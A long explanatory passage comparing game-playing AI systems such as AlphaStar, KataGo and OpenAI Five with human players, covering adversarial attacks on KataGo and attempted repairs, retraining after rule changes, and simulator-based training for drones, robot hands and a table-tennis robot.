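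| Race | AlphaStar's average | Humans' average | AlphaStar's fastest 0.1% | Humans' fastest 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | Above 554 | Above 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | Above 537 | Above 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | Above 823 | Above 1,663 |

The human peaks still include useless clicks, since nobody makes 1,663 considered decisions a minute. But AlphaStar was now slower than people both on average and at its peaks. In small training experiments, raising the speed limit made the agents weaker, possibly because they concentrated on battle control and neglected strategy. TLO wrote that the program's control "doesn't feel superhuman" and that the conditions were very fair. He had advised the team and co-wrote the paper, so he is not an independent judge.

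Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's public server and reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind tested its rating formula on TLO's recent games and got 6,334. By that formula, TLO would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent, 69% against the Terran one and 81% against the Zerg one. Each agent's rating comes from only 30 games and has an error of roughly 130 points either way, so the Protoss agent may have been TLO's equal. But AlphaStar can't be called superhuman when one professional's rating matched or exceeded those of all three agents.

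The online test was also deliberately blind, so opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not study it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing after players began to recognise the program. Blind testing measures ordinary strength well, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how easily people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly.

### A program trained only to beat KataGo

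Anyone can download KataGo, so researchers could test it much more thoroughly than the other programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe how they trained a second program, the attacker, with no other aim than beating KataGo. The training resembled AlphaZero's, with three main changes:

1. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo.
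2. When the attacker's search looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position, but the attack made no use of its internal numbers.
3. The attacker began with random play, so it first met early, weak versions of KataGo without search. It moved on to stronger ones as it won more often, and finally to the latest network with deeper and deeper searches.

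The first attacker exploited a technicality in the computer scoring rules, which count hopeless stones that people would normally agree to remove. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while such stones were still on the board. With a simple rule about when it could pass, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against this attacker.

The researchers repeated the training against the protected version, and the new attacker found a real weakness. In Go, a player captures an opponent's connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, too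 late to prevent it.

This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. More search helped KataGo only slowly. At 10 million simulations a move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 chip, about 14% of what KataGo's own training had used. At the prices used earlier for Go training, that would cost about $160,000 in 2019 or $4,800 in 2026.

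KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the attacker, which is a poor Go player. A single rating scale can't represent this cycle. Some theorists had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players.

People could copy the attack because it relies on a visible shape, not an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without a computer's help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a head start that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other people used the same attack to beat several strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. KataGo didn't adapt during these games, so a player could reuse a method that worked.

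### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with a ring attack under way to start 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 simulations a move. Further training against that network restored much of the attacker's strength.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, which can directly relate distant points on the board. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

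| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| More ring positions (December 2023) | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Still more positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
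| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking back the stone it needs.

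The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the nine-round experiment nearly always lost once KataGo searched more deeply, and each defence worked against the attacks KataGo had already met. But changing the size of the ring or the group inside it was often enough to beat KataGo again, although a person would find the new versions no harder to defend against. The May 2024 network had trained on more ring positions than the December 2023 one, yet it lost more often at 65,536 simulations. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, gives the attacker's win rate against the older network as 27% at that setting. Different attackers played the two networks, so the newer one was not necessarily weaker.

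The transformer experiment tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the usual type of network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. A transformer would not have that limitation, but the one tested lost to the same kind of attack. It was weaker than KataGo, and just short of superhuman by the estimate in *Adversarial policies in Go*, so the test does not rule out that a much stronger transformer would resist the attack. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board* guessed that the attacks push the disaster just beyond what the network can foresee. That fits the fact that deeper search helps, but doesn't explain why the attacks still work after 65,536 simulations.

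These tests stop at the network of May 2024. Later networks may resist better, but their higher ratings don't show it.

### A gap in the practice, or a rare flaw

KataGo may misjudge rings because it learned through self-play. Its training opponent was nearly always another version of KataGo, which misjudged rings in the same way and so didn't punish the mistake. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since the weakness appears in programs by different teams and in both types of network. If so, millions of games teach a program mostly about the positions that its own style of play produces. The failed repairs also support this explanation, because a player who understood why rings are dangerous wouldn't need separate training for each size of ring.

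Defenders of KataGo can reply that every player has weaknesses and that this one almost never matters. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo constantly since its release in 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. Finding it took a second program, thousands of chip-days and a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. Nobody can run that search on Lee Sedol, because he would remember how he lost the first ring of stones and avoid losing another.

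The best recent evidence about ordinary play comes from a match in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked human Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 after starting each game with two extra stones. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026) reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* that the stones were worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. The Korean newspaper 서울신문 (2026) reported in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* that he won by avoiding fights and playing for territory.

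Shin won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up about 12 points of his head start in one and 5 in the other. Three games is a small sample, and he could play safely once ahead. Still, the strongest person alive needed a head start and a time limit on the machine to win narrowly. This suggests that KataGo remains better than any person in ordinary play, though perhaps by less than its estimated lead of over 600 Elo points implies.

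Both views are partly right. The defenders' view predicts the result of a normal match, which the flaw would rarely affect. The first view better explains why the flaw exists and why training on examples has not removed it. KataGo's average strength decides the result in a tournament, but its worst mistakes decide it against people who can study a fixed program and try again. Pelrine could beat KataGo after giving it nine stones, while Shin, a far better player, needed a two-stone handicap.

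The other programs have had much less of this testing. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero that played Go, and the attacker won 65% of games when the copy used 800 simulations a move. AlphaStar's league trained its own attackers, called exploiters. Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods may leave fewer weaknesses than plain self-play, though they take more computation. But the exploiters could search for weaknesses only during DeepMind's 44-day run, and the public never had the chance to look for more.

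## Retraining when rules, patches or variants change

The matches described so far took place under rules the programs had practised. But video games change often. Valve releases patches that alter Dota 2's heroes, items and map, and Blizzard also patches StarCraft II. The rules of chess hardly change, but people also play variants of it. The best known, Fischer random chess or Chess960, shuffles the pieces on the back rows into one of 960 starting arrangements.

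After a change, a team can keep using its program as it is, continue training it under the new rules, or train a new program from scratch. It can also prepare for changes by training a program on many variants from the start.

### Playing on unchanged

Blizzard changed the pool of seven maps on its server a few weeks before DeepMind tested AlphaStar against people. Vinyals and colleagues didn't retrain the program, but had it play only on the four maps from its training that were still in the pool. This was within the normal rules, since people can also avoid maps as long as they keep at least four. But AlphaStar's grandmaster rating doesn't show how well it would have played on the other three maps.

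Chess gives a rough idea of how much an unfamiliar starting position can weaken a program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that plays without looking ahead. On Lichess it was rated 2054 in standard blitz chess but only 1539 in Fischer random, which shuffles the starting position. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 515 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 5%. Lichess rates the two games separately, though, so the gap is only a loose measure of lost strength.

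*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) examines the individual moves of a similar network, trained on more than 500 million positions labelled with Stockfish's preferred move. In ordinary positions, all the network's moves were legal and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. In Fischer random starting positions, 96% were legal but only 23% matched. The drop in matches exaggerates the problem, because a starting position offers many good moves, and 89% of the network's choices were among Stockfish's top ten. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched. The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over much better than its knowledge of how to use them.

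AlphaZero would probably lose less than these networks, because its search applies the exact rules and can correct some of the network's mistakes.

### Surgery on OpenAI Five

OpenAI wanted to beat professionals at the version of Dota 2 they were playing, so it moved OpenAI Five to new versions of the game during training, in August, December and April. The team also kept changing the program by adding inputs, actions and units to the network.

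The usual response to such changes is to train again from scratch. Berner and colleagues instead carried the trained network over with tools they called surgery. They did this more than twenty times in ten months, not counting many failed attempts. The last surgery moved the program to Dota 2 version 7.21d eight days before the match against OG.

The aim is for the new network to behave exactly as the old one did, so that training continues from the same level of skill. Suppose that one unit in a network adds up the outputs of two units in the layer below, which are 3 and 5, using weights of 2 and 1:

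2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11

Surgery adds a third unit to the lower layer. This unit gets random weights on its own inputs, so its output is arbitrary, say −4, but the connection from it to the upper unit gets a weight of 0:

2 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × (−4) = 11

The result is the same as before, and training can then raise or lower the 0 if the new unit proves useful. The random weights are necessary because new units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical.

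New inputs work in the same way. In October 2018 the team gave the network timers for events such as the arrival of neutral monsters, with every connection from the timers set to 0. In general, the condition for a successful surgery is that for every state of the game s,

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s))

E turns the game state into the old network's numerical input, π turns that input into a probability for each action, and the hats mark the new versions.

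OpenAI could only approximate this condition when it doubled the size of the network's memory layer. That layer feeds its output back into itself, so new units with large random weights would soon disturb the old ones, while new units with all weights set to 0 would stay identical to one another. OpenAI gave the new units small random weights, choosing the largest size that didn't noticeably lower the program's rating.

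When a game's rules change, the old behaviour may no longer be good. For some changes, including new versions of Dota 2, the OpenAI Five team could switch all the practice games over at once, because the old network played well enough to adapt. Where possible, it phased a change in, raising the share of practice games that used it from 0% to 100%. If the program's rating fell along the way, the team went back and tried again more slowly. The team learned to phase changes in after it let the network take over from a script, all at once, the decision to pay to bring a dead hero back early. The network made this decision worse than the script had. The rest of its strategy then adapted to games in which everyone misused the action, and its overall skill fell.

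For the first few hours after each surgery, the team had the network play without learning. They also had to operate carefully on every stored older version used as a practice opponent, since a version damaged by surgery would have played badly for the rest of the run.

Surgery was better at adding things than removing them. When an input became obsolete, the team left it in place and fed it a constant. An abandoned experiment left behind 128 parameters, and the program improved when someone set them to zero. OpenAI also avoided part of the change, as DeepMind did with the three new maps, by dropping one hero, Lich, from the final version because the December patch had changed his abilities significantly.

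At its average rate of 250 game-years a day, OpenAI Five would have played about 2,000 game-years under the new rules in the eight days before the OG match. A professional who played ten hours a day would have managed 80 hours in that time, about 220,000 times less. Berner and colleagues don't report how much strength the program lost when it switched versions, or how much practice it needed to recover.

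### Starting again

OpenAI's second training run, called Rerun, started from scratch with the final settings. It began on 18 May 2019 and took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of what the original run used. (Berner and colleagues give the end date as both 12 June and 12 July, but only July fits two months.) Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, equivalent to a lead of about 680 Elo points, and was still improving when the team stopped it.

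Surgery kept a strong program available throughout, but its skill levelled off below what a program trained from scratch could reach, perhaps partly because of habits it had formed under older rules. Rerun also used settings that OpenAI had found during the first run, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap came from surgery.

Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after each of about twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of ten. They admit that this comparison is naive, since they would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. At the same rate, restarting only for the three new versions of Dota 2 would have taken six months and 450 petaflop/s-days, less than the original run used. That assumes the team knew the final settings from the start. Even then, a two-month restart couldn't have produced a program in time for a match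 eight days after an update. Whether to restart depends largely on how long training takes compared with the time between changes.

Retraining from scratch can also cause new problems. When Rerun's agents could buy an item called the Divine Rapier from the beginning, their play deteriorated against reference opponents. With the item banned, they kept improving. The original agents encountered the Rapier only after months of training, when all five heroes already shared their rewards fully, and the team suspects that this is why they had no such trouble.

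DeepMind also trained from scratch when it studied new rules for chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of nine variants, plus one for ordinary chess. Most of the changes were small. One variant bans castling, another allows it only after the first ten moves, and another counts stalemate as a win. Others let pawns move sideways or backwards, or let players capture their own pieces.

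Each network trained for 1 million steps of 4,096 positions. Each position the program played was sampled 0.12 times on average, which implies about 34 billion positions per variant. At 80 to 92 moves a game, that is an estimated 370 to 430 million games, or eight to ten times as many as in AlphaZero's original chess run. The games played to learn a single rule change would fill about 7,000 to 8,000 careers of the middle-case grandmaster.

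Tomašev and colleagues wanted to see what near-best play looks like under each set of rules. They didn't test how quickly a network trained on ordinary chess could learn a variant, so these numbers don't show that AlphaZero needed that many games to adjust. The team also had no outside opponents to measure each network's strength against, so they relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion.

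### Moving a network to a related game

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, tested whether training on one variant of a game helps on another. They trained AlphaZero-style networks for 20 hours each on variants of nine board games, most of which differed only in board size. Each network then played 300 games on every other variant of its game against the network trained on that variant.

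Networks that moved from a small board to a larger one often won more than half their games without further training, and some won all of them. Games on small boards take less computing, so these networks had learned from more play in the same 20 hours. Networks that moved from a large board to a smaller one usually won fewer than half their games, though often still a fair number. When the shape of the board or the way to win changed, the networks hardly ever won. Networks that moved to a different game mostly failed too, but one trained on Minishogi, a smaller form of shogi, won 97% of its games at full shogi.

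The researchers then trained the moved networks for another 20 hours on the new variant. Many ended up about level with the network trained only on that variant, and many were stronger. A 50% win rate is disappointing here, because the moved network had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20. A few moved networks still lost nearly every game, especially when the new variant changed how a player wins. Earlier training can therefore hold a network back, at least over 20 hours of further training. The Dota 2 patches during OpenAI Five's training did not change the goal of the game, which may be one reason surgery worked so well.

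### Practising many variants from the start

KataGo is the best example of a program trained in advance for changes in the rules. Most copies of AlphaZero for Go can play on only one board size under one set of rules, but Wu varied both at random during KataGo's training. At first, 37.5% of its practice games used the standard 19-by-19 board, rising to 50% after two days. The rest used smaller boards, down to 9 by 9. Wu also varied the rules on repeating a position and capturing one's own stones, as well as komi, the points given to the second player as compensation. In 5% of games, Black could get free moves at the start. The network receives the current game's rules as inputs, so a single network can learn to play differently under each set of rules.

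Wu thinks this variety probably had only a limited effect on how fast KataGo learned, though he didn't run a test without it. KataGo still beat ELF OpenGo on the standard board with about a fiftieth of the computation. But this approach covers only changes that somebody anticipated, and OpenAI could not have trained OpenAI Five on a patch that Valve had not yet written.

OpenAI similarly drew heroes at random for each practice game. Training slowed very little when the pool grew from 5 heroes to 18. After the 2018 world championship, OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and the program reached about the 95th percentile of players. The program was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match, so OpenAI returned to a smaller pool.

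A later experiment looks more encouraging. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower than with 17, and suggest that a program with the full compute of Rerun could reach a similar level with about 20% more training time. But the experiment covered only the early part of training, at small scale, and the test games used five heroes. It mainly measured whether practising with many heroes slows learning of those five, not whether the program could play all 80 well.

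The 25-hero attempt is better evidence about expert play. OpenAI didn't establish why it fell short, but suggested as possible causes a network that was too small, poor matchmaking, and too little time for the new heroes to catch up with the old ones. If time was the problem, adding heroes late would be harder than including them from the start, much as a person struggles to learn a new hero when everyone else has mastered theirs.

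### What rule changes cost people

The most direct comparison between people and programs comes from Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed 15 games, mostly making them easier. For example, they stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, and the ice floes in Frostbite. About 130 people recruited online each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. The programs had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours at 60 frames a second.

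People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, which gained extra police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which got a new maze. The programs did much worse. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard ones, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally lost more.

A program can fail at an easier version of a game it has learned, as happened in Pong. The computer opponent in Pong always moves its paddle towards the ball, so over hundreds of hours of practice, programs had learned to work out where the ball was from the opponent's paddle instead of watching the ball itself. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the programs played worse, although the ball behaved as before.

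The researchers chose the 15 changes partly because most programs failed at them and people seemed likely to cope, so the results overstate how badly a typical change hurts a program. In a wider set of about 30 changes to 17 games, every program still lost points, but IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert players. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced these altered games, reports that programs trained on them consistently mastered the changes, so the programs' weakness is in applying what they learned to a changed game without further training.

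Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for the games that made AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar famous, for example by measuring how much strength professionals and programs each lose after a Dota 2 patch or a new StarCraft II map.

Fischer random chess at least removes one advantage that people spend years acquiring. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* argues that with 960 starting positions, knowledge of openings isn't very useful, and the strongest player will win without having to memorise long sequences. That doesn't tell us how much worse everyone plays. Ratings can't measure this either, because they are relative and would stay the same if every player became equally weaker. A better test would have a strong engine grade the same players' moves in standard and Fischer random chess.

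Still, strong players can start on a new variant straight away. The grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster game of chess without castling in December 2019, and a tournament followed in Chennai a month later. In that tournament, 89% of games had a winner, although draws are common in professional chess. The players may have made more mistakes in unfamiliar positions, but the new rule or a wide range of ability among them could also explain the lack of draws.

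A grandmaster can play a decent first game under new rules with no practice, but learning to play a variant well takes people longer. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people can judge a new rule properly only after many players have tried it for a long time, while AlphaZero could play the equivalent of decades of human chess in a day. AlphaZero may therefore be the first to find out how the game should be played.

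## Checking whether a task can be simulated well enough

DeepMind could train AlphaZero on new chess rules because a chess simulator is small and exact, and its programmers could change a rule by changing some code. Few tasks outside games come with software like that. To judge whether a task could have it, it helps to separate five things that a game simulator supplies:

- unlimited practice, because another game costs only computing
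- true consequences, because an action has the same effect in practice as in the contest
- a clear score
- free restarts, because a program that loses can begin again at once, from any position its programmers choose
- exact look-ahead, because a program can try out moves on a copy of the game before choosing one

| | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a start from human games |
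| True consequences | Yes | Yes, in a version with 17 heroes | Yes |
| Clear score | Win, draw or loss | Winning, plus a hand-made reward | Winning, plus rewards for following human play |
| Free restarts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact look-ahead during play | 800 simulations a move in training | No | No |

Later projects had to manage without one or more of these, which gives some idea of how much each one matters.

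### Looking ahead without the rules

Exact look-ahead was fairly easy to replace. DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, searches much as AlphaZero does but has no rules inside its search. AlphaZero used the rules there to work out the position after each imagined move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero learns a substitute from its own games:

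1. A neural network turns the current position into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. Given a hidden state and a possible move, the network predicts the next hidden state and any points scored on the way.
3. From each hidden state, the network also produces a policy and a value estimate.

The search repeats the last two steps to follow a line of play. In training, the network starts from a recorded position and receives the next five moves of that game. Training then corrects it wherever its predictions differ from the search's choice of moves, the points scored or the final result. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard. The search can continue past checkmate because the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

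MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model remained reliable in Go when MuZero searched for ten seconds a move, about 100 times longer than in training. The model was less reliable in Atari games, where searching beyond about 100 simulations did not improve play further.

However, MuZero still practised in the exact game. A program running the real rules carried out every move it played, listed the legal moves in the actual position, and determined who had won. Schrittwieser and colleagues hope the method will extend to real-world tasks that have no perfect simulator. It could remove the need for an exact simulator when looking ahead, but the learner would still need a source of practice.

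MuZero's Atari results also suggest that a system can stay far ahead of human testers with much less practice, though its scores fall. After 20 billion frames of each game, or about ten and a half years at 60 frames a second, its median score was about 20 times the human level. A version limited to 200 million frames, a hundredth as many, had a median of about seven times the human level. It got more out of each game by searching old positions again with its latest network.

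### Randomising the simulator

A robot's simulator always gets some consequences wrong, because nobody can measure every source of friction or delay exactly. A program that practises in it may come to depend on details that the real machine doesn't share. One remedy, called domain randomisation, is to vary those details:

1. Engineers build a simulator using their best estimate of each physical quantity, such as a motor's strength.
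2. For each practice attempt, the simulator draws every quantity at random from a range around that estimate.
3. A single network trains on all these versions, so it can't rely on any exact value.
4. The engineers run the network on the real robot. If the robot's true values fall within the ranges, it behaves like one more version of the simulator.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes how OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The simulator varied the friction, the weights and sizes of objects, and the strength of the hand's joints, among other things. Without this variation, the program needed about three years of simulated practice to do well in the simulator, but its median trial on the real hand ended without a single successful turn. Adding the variation increased the practice needed to about 100 simulated years and raised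 the median on the real hand to 13 successful turns in a row.

An inexact simulator can therefore be good enough if the learner practises much more, in this case about 33 times as much. This was practical because OpenAI's computers simulated the 100 years in about 50 hours. A year later, OpenAI's robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A conventional algorithm chose which face to turn, and the hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time.

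### Correcting the simulator with real flights

Another remedy is to measure the simulator's errors and add them to the simulation. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) did this for a drone called Swift. In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from a camera on the drone, and steer it through gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more. Swift flew itself, using only its onboard sensors and computer.

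Its training went as follows:

1. A hundred simulated drones practised on a model of the track for 100 million steps in total, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The reward was mainly for getting closer to the next gate, with a penalty for crashing.
2. The real drone flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while cameras around the room recorded its exact position.
3. The team compared these recordings with what the drone's own sensors had reported and with how the simulator expected it to move.
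4. They added both kinds of error to the simulator. To correct the drone's motion, the simulator looked up the five most similar moments from the real flights and averaged the errors recorded there. The sensor errors were more random, so it generated new ones with the same pattern.
5. The network trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator and then raced.

Kaufmann and colleagues give the amount of practice in steps, not hours. If a step covers a hundredth of a second, each practice attempt lasted up to 15 seconds, close to the length of one of the real flights. On that assumption, an unofficial estimate of Swift's training is about 330 hours, or two weeks of nonstop flying, and the real flights made up about one part in 24,000 of it. OpenAI Five trained for far longer, 394 million hours.

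The human pilots had a week to practise on the same track. Each pilot's recorded laps, between 331 and 469, probably add up to less than an hour of flying, so Swift practised several hundred times as much on that track. But the pilots had also flown many other tracks over the years, while Swift had learned only this one.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. A drone only as good as its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the win count alone doesn't show that Swift was better. Swift's fastest race time also beat the best human time by half a second. On average, it took off 120 milliseconds sooner than the pilots, which helped in such short races.

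The corrections seem to have been essential. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three other controllers: a network trained in an idealised simulator, a network trained with randomisation, and a conventional program that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four could fly the track under ideal conditions. When the team made either the drone's motion or its sensor readings more realistic, Swift still completed the track every time, but none of the others completed a lap. The others improved when given the same data on sensor errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

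This method required cameras around the room to measure the errors, and the corrections applied to one drone on one track. Swift's vision could fail if the lighting changed. It also received no information about its opponent, so it couldn't slow down to protect a lead. Four of its ten losses involved a collision with the other drone.

### Drone races without measuring equipment

Later teams had to work without the cameras. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that one autonomous drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment, but was only "competitive" with a champion in an arena without it.

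A stronger result came from a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, laid out a track of 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long, and banned outside tracking systems. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program, developed at Delft University of Technology, which used one camera and a motion sensor. It trained in a simulator that varied most physical quantities by 40% to 50%. At 40%, a motor with an estimated top speed of 3,100 could be given any top speed between 1,860 and 4,340 in a given attempt.

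MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Each round was a single race. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three champions, who had presumably crashed or missed a gate, and none for MonoRace in the final. MonoRace finished the two earlier rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the two human pilots who raced for third place took 19.14 and 19.71. MonoRace was clearly faster, but three races are weak evidence of how often it would win.

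In the Delft team's real flights, finishing times closely matched the simulated average. Simulated crash rates were a poorer guide to real ones because the simulator didn't accurately model errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. The team therefore trained several networks, from fast and risky to slow and safe. The safest completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, and some of the failures came from faulty hardware or unfinished software.

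A crash could also knock a real drone's camera out of line, a problem simulated drones don't have. After a crash, the team flew a lap with one of its safer networks, compared where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have appeared, and used the difference to recalculate the camera's angle.

Free restarts can also leave a program unprepared to recover from a crash. In Swift's simulator, a crash ended the attempt and a new one began at a random gate, so the program never practised carrying on. Human pilots can crash at full speed and keep racing if the drone still works. That difference helped to decide the best-of-nine final in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, in which the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone 5–4 (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The autonomous drone clipped a gate in the last race and couldn't recover.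 Its team, whose institute published the article, also blamed changes in lighting and the disturbed air behind other drones.

### Table tennis, where winning could not be the score

A drone's progress around a track is easy to measure, but the quality of a table tennis shot depends largely on what the opponent does next. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a robot arm built by Sony's AI division. Ace learned its rally play entirely in simulation, by practising single shots rather than playing matches. Each attempt began with a ball flying towards the robot and ended when the robot hit or missed it. The score depended on whether the robot returned the ball over the net and, in some versions, on where the ball landed and how it spun.

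Dürr and colleagues explain that they couldn't use winning as the score without a model of how people behave in a rally. Two simulated robots could perhaps have played each other for points, but they would have learned to beat a robot's reach and habits rather than a person's. Ace therefore learned strokes in simulation, and a separate part of the system chose which kind of stroke to play. That part chose at random in some matches, and in others it used hand-written rules or a model trained on which shots had won points for elite players.

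In April 2025 Ace played under official rules, except that each game ended at 11 points even without a two-point lead. It won three of five matches against elite players with more than ten years of intensive training. It lost both matches against professionals, winning one game out of seven.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace did much better against professionals a year later. The matches were best of three games, and Ace played some opponents several times in a day.

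| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Share of matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
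| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

Ace beat the best women it faced but had mixed results against men ranked far lower in the men's rankings. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, which would make it a strong professional but not superhuman. Ace also had nine cameras around the court and three more systems to measure the ball's spin, which no human player has. Apart from Shiomi, each opponent appears on only one date, so people have had little chance to look for Ace's weaknesses.

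Sony's team used real matches to correct its simulator's models of how the ball flies and bounces off the table and the racket, and added the professionals' shots to the ones Ace practised against. Sony AI says that Ace "must progressively play stronger players in the real world" to gather this experience. The team also gave Ace larger networks, stronger motors and faster ball detection, so the results don't show how much the better simulator contributed.

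### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics and software have some of the advantages of a game simulator, with no physics to model incorrectly. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and a computer can run a program on thousands of test cases in seconds. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so a learner can restart as often as needed. In 2026 work, an AI agent rewrote a Pokémon battle simulator, and the old version supplied the correct result for any battle used to test the new one. But a proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving or whether its formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, and a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought of. Self-play gives a beginner an opponent of its own strength, which it beats about half the time. Mathematics provides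 no such opponent, and random attempts at a hard theorem nearly always fail, so someone has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

### Persuasion, business and biology

Other tasks lack several of the five properties at once. Persuasion shows why adding more practice wouldn't be enough. OpenAI Five's 394 million hours of practice would fill about 2.4 billion conversations of ten minutes each. If 10,000 people took part for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would need about 20 years to hold them. At $15 an hour, their pay would come to about $5.9 billion. (This calculation is unofficial, and the pay rate is an assumption.)

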